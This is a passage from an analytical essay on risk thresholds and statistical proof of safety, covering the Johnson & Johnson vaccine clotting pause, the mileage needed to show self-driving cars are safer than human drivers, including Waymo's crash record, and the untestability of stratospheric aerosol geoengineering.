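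One trial participant, a 25-year-old man, developed a clot in the brain with a low platelet count after vaccination, and the company paused the trial in October 2020 to investigate. At a rate of 3 per million, the chance of any case among so few people was about 1 in 15. But one case was not enough to establish that the vaccine was responsible, and the trial resumed. Doctors recognised the pattern only after millions of people had received this vaccine and the similar one made by AstraZeneca.

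During the ten-day pause, the CDC's count rose from 6 cases to 15, including three deaths, among nearly 8 million doses. All 15 patients were women. The rate was 7 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million for older women.

The CDC's advisers compared these rates with the baseline risk from Covid-19. For women over 50 the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, since a million doses would prevent hundreds of deaths and cause about one case of clotting. For younger women the CDC's model predicted that the vaccine would prevent hundreds of hospital admissions, but that the number of deaths prevented would only about equal the number of clotting cases caused. Roughly one clotting case in five had been fatal, so the vaccine would still prevent more deaths than it caused. On 23 April the advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume its use for all adults, and the FDA added a warning.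 Some who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

This comparison assumed that the alternative was no vaccine. A 30-year-old American who could get Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine a week later was choosing between a small risk of clotting and a week without protection, so her break-even risk was far lower. Denmark, which had other vaccines and few infections, left Johnson & Johnson's out of its national programme in May 2021. That December the CDC recommended the other vaccines over it, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted it mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. By then the FDA had confirmed 60 clotting cases and nine deaths, or 3.2 cases and about half a death per million doses. The estimated rate had risen somewhat since the pause, but the bigger change was that other vaccines were now widely available.

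### Too fast, too slow

Peter Doshi, an editor at the *BMJ*, objected in October 2020 that the Covid-19 vaccine trials mostly counted mild illness and were too small to show whether the vaccines prevented hospital admissions or deaths. He was right about the design. Moderna's trial later provided some evidence that its vaccine prevented severe illness, because all 30 severe cases were in the placebo group. A trial designed around deaths would have needed many more participants or much more time.

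Others thought the FDA had been too slow. Pfizer applied on 20 November 2020, and the agency authorised the vaccine on 11 December, nine days after Britain. More than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 in those three weeks. An earlier decision would have saved only some of them, since the company had few doses at first and protection takes time to develop. Still, with so many people dying, the FDA needed a good reason for each day it took. Its reason was that its staff analysed the raw data themselves and presented the results to outside advisers in public, which might also persuade hesitant people to take the vaccine.

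The wait for two months of follow-up is easier to defend, since a common harm that appeared after five weeks would have affected millions of people. Waiting to rule out a harm as rare as 3 per million would have been much harder to justify, because it would have meant vaccinating about 46 times as many people as Johnson & Johnson's trial did, during a winter when Covid-19 killed around 3,000 Americans a day.

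The pause drew the fiercest criticism. The statistician Nate Silver said that day that it would get people killed and make others afraid of vaccines, and that the officials did not understand cost-benefit analysis. In polls by YouGov, the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%. Demand for all the vaccines was also starting to slow, so it is hard to tell how many people the pause deterred.

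US officials had a better case for pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine than six clots in 6.8 million doses suggests. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could make this condition worse, so they needed a warning quickly. The early count was also likely to be too low, and it later rose from 6 cases to 15. The vaccine made up less than 5% of the doses given in the United States, so most people could get another one. South Africa, which suspended the same vaccine that week, had far fewer alternatives. The US agencies could perhaps have warned doctors and younger women without stopping vaccinations for everyone else. They had not said in advance what rate of serious harm would justify a pause, so they had to decide within days, in public, based on six cases.

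By May 2025 most Americans had some immunity, so the baseline risk had changed again. Makary and Prasad announced that the FDA would generally want new placebo-controlled trials before approving Covid-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. They argued that the benefit for this group had become uncertain. A lower baseline risk justifies asking for more evidence, but it also makes the evidence harder to collect. If only 1% of unvaccinated participants fell ill during a trial of a vaccine with 50% efficacy, the trial would need about 20,000 participants to produce 150 cases. The virus might also have changed by the time the results arrived.

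## Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers, who cover trillions of miles a year and whose serious crashes are mostly recorded by the police, so there is no need to recruit a comparison group and give it a placebo, as vaccine researchers must. A natural threshold would be to allow the cars on the road once they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Ten years ago, two researchers calculated that no developer could show that its cars met this threshold by test-driving them before the public started using them.

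### How many miles are enough

In 2013 road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher. Even if they had no fatal crashes, they would need to drive 275 million miles to show this with 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, since human driving produces about three deaths over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and that standard of proof would require 64 million miles without a fatal crash.

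Even very safe cars will probably have some fatal crashes over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate. Estimating it to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human death rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are safer than human drivers requires 11 billion miles if they are 20% safer, and 215 billion if they are 5% safer.

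| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

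Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, because they treated the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and a car that beat the human drivers of one decade might not beat those of the next. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone, and recommended pilot studies, with rules that regulators would revise as the evidence came in.

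### What a clean record promises

Suppose a fleet did complete 275 million miles without a death. The chance that it would complete another 275 million is only about one half. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published this result in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a paper about programs on which lives depend. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of m more clean miles after n clean ones is

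n / (n + m).

When m equals n, this is 1/2. Being 95% sure of no death in the next m miles takes a record of 19m miles without one, so the fleet's 275 million miles without a death would allow 95% confidence for only the next 14 million or so. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock. The record makes it unlikely that the cars are worse than human drivers, but even cars a good deal better than human drivers would quite often kill someone in the next 275 million miles.

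Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter targets than the human death rate. Aviation regulators want each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from past accidents. Airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators divided that tenth among about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which gives one in a billion flight hours for each.

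By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to complete it. Aircraft engineers therefore rely on analysis and backup systems, as nuclear engineers do, but the analysis can be wrong. Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond when new flight-control software on its 737 MAX received false readings from a sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

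Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, human driving in America causes one death in about 3.7 million hours. The target for a single kind of aircraft failure is about 270 times stricter, so the makers of self-driving cars had an easier threshold to meet. But a small test fleet still could not drive the 275 million miles needed to show that they had met it.

### The cost of waiting

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that some people would object to anything short of eliminating risk, and that perfection might be unattainable. RAND then tried to estimate how many deaths such a demand would cause. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) described a model that calculates annual road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user supplies assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are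 at first, how fast they improve and how much people drive. The results depend on these assumptions and are not forecasts in themselves.

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare allowing self-driving cars to go on sale when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Releasing the cars at 10% saved more lives than waiting in most of the scenarios in the near term, and in all of them in the long term.

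In one example, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, and by 2060 they account for 80% of all miles driven. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, sales begin in 2040, and the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, even though people adopt them faster.

Very little of this difference comes from the 10% safety advantage itself. If cars 10% safer than human drivers cover 5% of all miles, they prevent 0.5% of road deaths, or fewer than 200 a year at 2016 levels. Early release does better mainly because adoption starts sooner and the cars improve with the miles they drive. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could roughly match early release if the cars improved quickly without wide use, but they thought this implausible.

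The example also leaves out the possibility of a public backlash. Kalra acknowledged that a crash by even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all, and said that the right threshold was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Suppose a backlash after early release would end the industry for good, so that no lives were saved, while late release carried no such risk. By her figures, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47% (1 minus 580,000/1,100,000).

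A backlash did come, for one company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Its competitor Waymo kept operating and expanded. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company, Nuro, and said that he had no influence on the research.)

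### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo grew out of Google's project and runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo (2026) reported in June that the taxis had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. By the end of June, according to Waymo's next update, the total had reached 271.3 million miles and the reduction was 95%. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and percentages.

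| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The gap between 3 serious crashes and 58 is far too wide to be luck, even though 3 is a small count. The usual 95% range for the long-run average behind a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human figure is right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

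Waymo's cars have also driven more than the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock estimated it would take to detect a 20% reduction in injuries. The cars now cover over 4 million miles a week, about ten times as much as the hundred-car fleet the two researchers imagined.

The company reached this point through staged deployment, which means starting on a small scale and expanding as evidence accumulates. It tested the cars with safety drivers, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, and later added other cities. A small first stage exposes a bad design while limiting the harm it does. If a car were ten times as dangerous as a human driver, a million miles would produce about eight injuries instead of the usual 0.8, enough to notice, but only about 0.1 deaths. American regulators have used the same principle. RAND describes a rule that let a company sell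 no more than 2,500 vehicles a year under each exemption from the federal safety standards.

Waymo's experience also weakens the case for releasing cars that are only 10% safer. By January 2025 its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver, with 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. They needed some real-world use to become this safe, but far less than the mass adoption in Kalra and Groves's example, since 56.7 million miles is about one fifty-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. The result may not carry over to private cars, because a taxi fleet that one company maintains and keeps to selected areas may be easier to make safe than a car that anyone can buy and drive anywhere.

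### Deaths are harder to judge

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human driving would result in about three deaths in 271 million miles, compared with the 58 crashes with serious or fatal injuries in the table. With so few expected, even zero deaths would barely be enough to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower.

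Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault, but a fair comparison has to include both, because the human rate of 1.09 also includes deaths in crashes that blameless drivers could not avoid.

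The rule of three therefore no longer applies to the total number of deaths, although a version that allows for failures does. Each death raises the number of miles needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 5 | 965 million |

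With two deaths and no more, Waymo would reach the required 578 million miles around the end of 2027, at 4 million miles a week. If its cars really have 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, they have about an 87% chance of covering that distance with two or fewer. Kalra and Paddock calculated a far longer distance, 11 billion miles, because they assumed a car only 20% safer, and a small improvement takes many more miles to prove than a large one.

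Waymo offers other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced a driver responding to someone else's mistake. These results are encouraging, but replaying human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only a computer would cause.

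Calculations based on miles assume that each mile is a separate trial, but Waymo's cars share software, so a faulty update could affect thousands of them on the same day. For that danger, each update is one trial. After 100 updates without a disaster, the risk from the next one could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, however many miles the cars drove in between. Waymo checks each new version against a safety case before releasing it, and says this process, not the crash record, is its basis for calling the cars safe enough.

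### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol was a factor in 41% of American fatal crashes. A rough check is to assume that it was also a factor in 41% of the 58 serious crashes and remove those. That would leave human drivers with about 34, and Waymo's 3 would still be 91% fewer. Old cars don't explain the result either. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re analyzed insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

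Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, so Waymo raises their injury-crash figure to allow for the 32% that the federal road safety agency estimates go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. The figure for serious crashes has no such correction, so that comparison may be a little unfair to Waymo. The company also adjusts for where its cars drive within each city, but not for the time of day.

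Critics have a stronger case when they question how far the result extends. Quartz, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, noted that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, that there have been few serious crashes, and that much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo publishes the files behind its figures, and the crash reports go to federal regulators, so outsiders can check the calculations, but they still depend on the company for the number of miles. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a comment published by Waymo that the consistency of the results across cities strengthened the conclusions.

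*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) is concerned with what a robotaxi will do in exceptional situations, even if it is safer on an average road. For example, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. An event like this barely changes an injury rate, although a blocked ambulance could matter a great deal.

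The figures may not apply elsewhere either. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that results from American cities would hold on London's complex roads. Britain's roads are also safer than America's. In 2023 crashes killed 1,624 people in Britain over about 334 billion vehicle miles, which is less than half the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Self-driving cars would have to drive more than 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than Britain's.

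### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to publish safety principles for deciding which cars may drive themselves. Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had considered requiring a self-driving car to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. Everyone who answered their consultation thought the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. In 2022 the Commissions left the choice to ministers.

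Ministers chose the competent and careful driver as the standard, and the Act made that the minimum, so the government could still have asked for more. In June 2026 the Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles*, proposed to keep the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. This is stricter than a standard based on the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

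The department gave several reasons for not setting a standard higher than careful and competent driving. Nobody had defined a higher standard, and many of the behaviours people suggested for one were already expected of careful and competent drivers. A draft United Nations regulation, due to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it, also uses the careful and competent standard, so a stricter British rule would impose extra requirements on manufacturers. That would delay the introduction of cars that might save lives. The first reason is weak, since the department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving had emerged either. The argument about delay is better, and is essentially Kalra and Groves's.

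Some people had proposed a numerical standard, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safest few per cent of them. The department declined because early British trials would be too small to show whether a car met the standard, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a car. The draft instead has ten principles based mainly on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic laws, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. Government agencies have already adapted the framework used by driving examiners for assessing self-driving cars.

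A test of behaviour has an end point, so manufacturers can meet it. But the department assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers, and it offers little evidence. An examiner can learn a lot from watching a learner for 40 minutes, because people who can handle a roundabout usually know that a child may follow a ball into the road. Software that passes the same test could still fail in a way no human would.

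The Act also requires the government to monitor the cars once they are in use and report each year on whether they meet the standard and improve road safety. The draft sets no number for authorisation or for this annual review, though the reasons for avoiding one are weaker for the review, because by then the government should have data on injuries, if not on deaths.

People had raised similar concerns in some of the 80 responses to the Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence. Some objected that the approach relied too much on safety cases written by manufacturers. Others thought the human benchmark was too low, because the public holds railways and airlines to much stricter standards. One proposal was to judge a car's engineering and testing before release, then compare the car with human drivers as data accumulated.

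The consultation on the draft statement of safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transport, replied that the cars should do more than match careful and competent drivers. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft but wanted clear definitions and objective measures. The minister, Lightwood, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final version would come before it in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

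### How much safer the public wants them to be

The Department for Transport held six workshops in three places for its study *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). Participants moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous, and some liked the idea of using the advanced driving test as the benchmark. A separate survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that many people did not treat safety as a priority, but that a standard above careful and competent could raise support considerably.

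In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people what frequency of traffic deaths they would accept, some for self-driving cars and others for human drivers. Comparing the two sets of answers, Liu and colleagues concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be "tolerable". For the risk to be "broadly acceptable", half the respondents wanted it to be about one hundredth of the current risk on the roads. HSE used the same two terms for nuclear plants.

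Being four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet that level if deaths have fallen as much. Its 95% reduction in serious crashes makes it about 19 times as safe on that measure, well short of 100 times.

In three studies with more than 4,500 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*) found a reason people may reject a self-driving car that is merely safer than the average driver. Most people think they drive better than average, so such a car seems to them like a step down. Many are mistaken about their own driving, but a sober and attentive driver is safer than an average that includes drunk drivers. A self-driving car therefore has to be safer to reduce that driver's risk than to reduce the risk to the public as a whole.

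People who ask for self-driving cars to be 100 times less deadly than human drivers may get them eventually, but nobody could prove in advance that the cars meet that standard. Showing it at 95% confidence would take about 27 billion miles without a death. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need roughly 130 years to drive that far. If self-driving cars did all of America's driving, they would cover the same distance in less than four days.

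## Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to offset global warming by spreading tiny particles some 20 kilometres above the ground, where they would reflect a little sunlight back into space. It is one form of solar geoengineering, which also includes brightening clouds over the sea with salt spray. Nobody can try out a cooler climate on a single city, whereas a city can test self-driving cars by allowing a hundred and counting the crashes before it allows more. As a safety measure, stratospheric aerosol injection would affect everyone on Earth at once, including people who had refused it.

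Volcanic eruptions are good evidence that reflecting sunlight would cool the planet. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where the gas formed droplets of sulphuric acid, and in 1992 the world was about 0.5°C cooler. The effect faded as the droplets fell out of the air, so aircraft would have to keep replenishing an artificial layer. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, estimate that reflecting about 1% of incoming sunlight would offset all the warming from greenhouse gases since 1850. They work for Stardust, a company that is developing particles to reflect sunlight.

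The greenhouse gases would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans. In *Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering*, the climate scientist Alan Robock lists other effects to expect based on volcanic eruptions, including ozone loss, altered rainfall, whiter skies and less solar power.

### The testing problem

In 2010 Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody could test the method without putting it fully into use. Engineers could test a nozzle on an aircraft, but gas sprayed into an existing cloud makes its droplets grow, and larger droplets cool the Earth less effectively. Researchers would therefore have to maintain a cloud to learn how much sulphur a given amount of cooling requires. They would also have to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation in the weather. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009, each no more than a tenth of Pinatubo's size, had no measurable effect on the climate.

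A test with effects large enough to measure would need roughly 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year for about a decade. In simulations by the philosopher Martin Bunzl and three colleagues, that amount reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect the food and water of more than 2 billion people. Bunzl, quoted in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is 'Untested and Untestable'*, said that doctors can test a vaccine on one person without endangering anyone else, but nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere".

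David Keith, Ken Caldeira and two colleagues replied in *Can we test geoengineering?* that use on a reduced scale could meaningfully test the climate's response within a decade. According to *Does Testing Really Equal Deployment?* (2011), they accepted that such tests could not give definitive answers about full-scale use.

The two groups are less far apart than they seem, because some effects are much easier to detect than others. Suppose a quantity varies by chance from year to year with standard deviation σ, and the particles change it by δ. Comparing n years of use with n years without, at 95% confidence, requires roughly

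n = 2 × (1.645 × σ/δ)².

Average global temperature varies by about 0.1°C from year to year. A test at a tenth of the strength needed for 1°C of cooling would lower it by 0.1°C, which would take between five and six years to detect. Monsoon rainfall in India varies by about 10%. If cooling at full strength reduced it by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, detecting the change would take about 22 years. At a tenth of the strength it would take a hundred times as long, or nearly 2,200 years. These estimates assume that each year is independent and ignore the background warming trend, so real tests would probably take longer.

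Keith and Caldeira's group was therefore right about temperature, and Robock's group was right about the effects that matter most to farmers. Waxman and colleagues, who have good reason to want a workable test, accept that small experiments cannot determine how the climate would respond, and that natural swings in regional climate can hide that response for years or even decades.

### Starting small anyway

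Small experiments can still answer narrower questions, such as how quickly droplets grow in the first hours or whether a mineral dust damages ozone. Reflective, an American non-profit, has based a plan on this idea, the *SAI Research Roadmap*. It begins with two to three years of work on existing evidence. Small outdoor releases would follow over four to eight years, and then tests of how particles spread around the world, over four to eleven years. Researchers would have to pass decision points along the way, and would begin cooling the planet only in the last phase, while watching for surprises. Reflective estimates that the small releases would reduce uncertainty about the particles' cooling effect by about 25%, and the global tests by about 66%, but these figures don't cover uncertainty about rainfall.

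Waxman and colleagues propose a gradual increase too. Their intermediate stage would reflect about 0.1% of incoming sunlight, which is similar to the variation over the sun's 11-year cycle. Satellites could then measure whether the particles reflect as much as predicted, and a very large mistake about temperature would show up within several years. But if the effect on the monsoon were ten times worse than expected, this stage would produce the change that scientists had expected from full use, and on the figures above that change would still take 22 years to detect. Staged deployment therefore gives much weaker protection here than it did for Waymo.

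### Judged alone or against warming

If tests cannot settle beforehand whether the particles are safe, the choice of comparison becomes very important. A government can ask how much harm the particles would do, or whether a warmer world would be safer with them than without them.

*Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* (Harding, Vecchi and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison for deaths. For the direct harm, it uses an earlier estimate that enough sulphate particles to cool the planet by 1°C in 2040 would cause 26,000 extra deaths a year through air pollution and ozone loss. Among 9 billion people, that is about 3 deaths per million a year, roughly three times the risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable, so the measure looks like a serious public health hazard when considered by itself.

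The estimate of the benefit combines a climate model with data from 40 countries on how death rates vary with temperature, and allows for people growing richer and adapting. In 2080, in a world 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, 1°C of cooling would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year. That is about 4 deaths per 100,000 people, 13 times the direct harm.

The answer changes again with the climate model and the date. The table gives central estimates for 1°C of cooling.

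| Deaths counted | Climate model and period | Change per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution and ozone loss only | Earlier estimate, 2040 | +0.3 |
| These plus heat and cold | Main model, 2080 | −4 |
| These plus heat and cold | Second model, 2040s | +2 |
| These plus heat and cold | Second model, end of century | −8 |

The 90% interval for temperature deaths in the main model is very wide, from 2.7 million fewer a year to 1.2 million more. Harding and colleagues put the probability that the benefits exceed the direct harms at 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of net harm. With the threshold set at break-even, the approval rule allows use only if a wrongful approval is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If it is twice as bad, the rule therefore rejects use, even though the central estimate is 13 to 1 in favour.

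Even if the particles did no direct harm, the probability of a benefit would rise only to 65%, because most of the uncertainty is about how temperature will affect deaths in a richer, better adapted world. The same uncertainty applies to cooling by any other means. Harding and colleagues estimate that, degree for degree, reflecting sunlight prevents slightly more temperature-related deaths than cutting emissions does. If a government demanded 95% confidence that a policy would reduce these deaths, emissions cuts would almost certainly fail the test as well. Emissions cuts have other benefits, but the example shows that a standard that sounds prudent can rule out measures few people consider reckless.

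The comparison probably favours geoengineering in one respect. The main simulation dims the sun by 1.7%, evenly and without interruption, and contains no particles, whereas a real programme would depend on governments with competing interests. The calculation also leaves out crop failures and war. Harding and colleagues, who include Keith, say that a favourable ratio cannot by itself justify going ahead.

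### The case for refusing

Some opponents have concluded from the testing problem that governments should give up the technology. Hundreds of researchers have signed an open letter calling for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Governments that joined would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it, deploy it or promote it in international bodies.

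A group of lawyers and scientists gave the proposal a legal basis in November 2026. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), the group argues that precaution in international law ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. For solar geoengineering, nobody can obtain that evidence safely, since any programme large enough to provide it would impose the risks it was meant to measure. The group openly accepts that the burden of proof therefore cannot be met and treats this as a reason to stop, but it would leave ordinary climate research unrestricted.

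The argument depends on the possible harm being substantial, and opponents have several reasons to think it is. The effects would be uneven. In Harding and colleagues' main model, cooling lowers death rates for 65% of the world's people and raises them for the other 35%. The gains go mostly to hot, poor regions, and many people would consider that a point in its favour. Rainfall is less predictable. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that for some regions the models differ even on whether it would increase or decrease.

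Stopping suddenly could be worse than never starting. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide whose warming they had masked would stay for centuries. If a war or an economic collapse grounded the aircraft while they were offsetting 1°C of warming, much of that degree could return within a decade or so, several times faster than the world is warming now. A second fleet in another country would reduce this danger, since its owners would have some months to take over, provided they agreed that the programme should continue.

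Opponents also expect the prospect of cheap cooling to weaken efforts to cut emissions. Harding and colleagues' calculation assumes the same emissions with and without the particles, so it leaves this effect out. If the particles provided 1°C of cooling but led to enough extra emissions to add 0.3°C of warming, the world would be 0.7°C cooler while the programme lasted. Once the programme ended, the world would be 0.3°C hotter than if it had never begun, with more acidic oceans. Nobody knows how much the programme would add to emissions, and the amount could vary a great deal from one government to another.

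Consent may be the hardest problem, because better science would not solve it. No world body has clear authority to choose a global temperature, and a country that expected to lose from the choice could not opt out. Wewerinke-Singh, the lead author of the legal argument, and her colleagues particularly object to the idea that letting people help oversee research can substitute for giving them the power to decide. Reflecting sunlight would almost certainly fail Fischhoff's test, which requires that nobody lose on balance, unless the winners compensated the losers.

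### Warming as the alternative

Continued warming would fail Fischhoff's test too, and nobody has obtained the world's consent to it. Supporters of research argue that a government that refuses solar geoengineering until someone proves it safe has chosen the risks of warming without examining them. Mark Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, justifies the British research programme he directs partly on the grounds that current policies lead to at least 2.8°C of warming. Waxman and colleagues say that any government deciding whether to use solar geoengineering would have to compare its risks with those of warming, although their own proposal does not attempt this comparison.

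Wewerinke-Singh's group would reject the choice between particles and unchecked warming. It wants governments to phase out fossil fuels, and argues that geoengineering would make that harder. The disagreement is about the baseline risk, which depends on what governments will do. A non-use agreement would not itself cut emissions, and the UN climate conference in Antalya ended without agreement on its main decision, so a baseline of rapid cuts looks optimistic.

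That supports studying geoengineering more than using it. Wrongly refusing to deploy it in 2026 would do little harm, because nobody has a system ready. The harm from refusing to do research would appear in a few decades, if a government wanted to act and knew no more than it does today. The opponents' best answer is their fear that research budgets and companies would create political pressure to deploy it whatever the results showed. If they are right, the decision about research is partly a decision about deployment.

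### What became of the experiments

Outdoor experiments have so far been tiny, and several planned ones never took place. *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, a history by SRM360, a website that covers the field, identifies only nine outdoor activities, some of which may not count as experiments.

In 2012 British researchers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high. Campaigners opposed the project, known as SPICE, but the researchers cancelled the test after it emerged that two people involved had a patent on related technology. Scientists on Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, wanted to release a small amount of chalk dust from a steerable balloon and fly back through the plume to measure it. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, and environmental groups objected to a flight planned for 2021 from Kiruna in northern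 Sweden, and it never took place. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

That April, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The city council learned of the work from a newspaper and soon voted unanimously to stop it.

The physical danger in these cases was slight. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a proposed experiment that would release about a kilogram of particles, far less than an aircraft emits in one flight. According to SRM360, governance experts suggest that opponents object to the "symbolic act of going outside", which makes eventual use seem more real. If so, a lower limit on the risk of each experiment would not have satisfied them, because their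 concern was what the experiments might lead to.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to avoid these difficulties by publishing its conditions first. Its *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes a £56.8 million programme with five outdoor experiments. The effects of each must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and no experiment may release toxic material. Independent assessors must publish a report on the environmental and legal issues, and the researchers must consult local people. An oversight committee then makes a public recommendation, which ARIA's leaders can overrule if they explain why.

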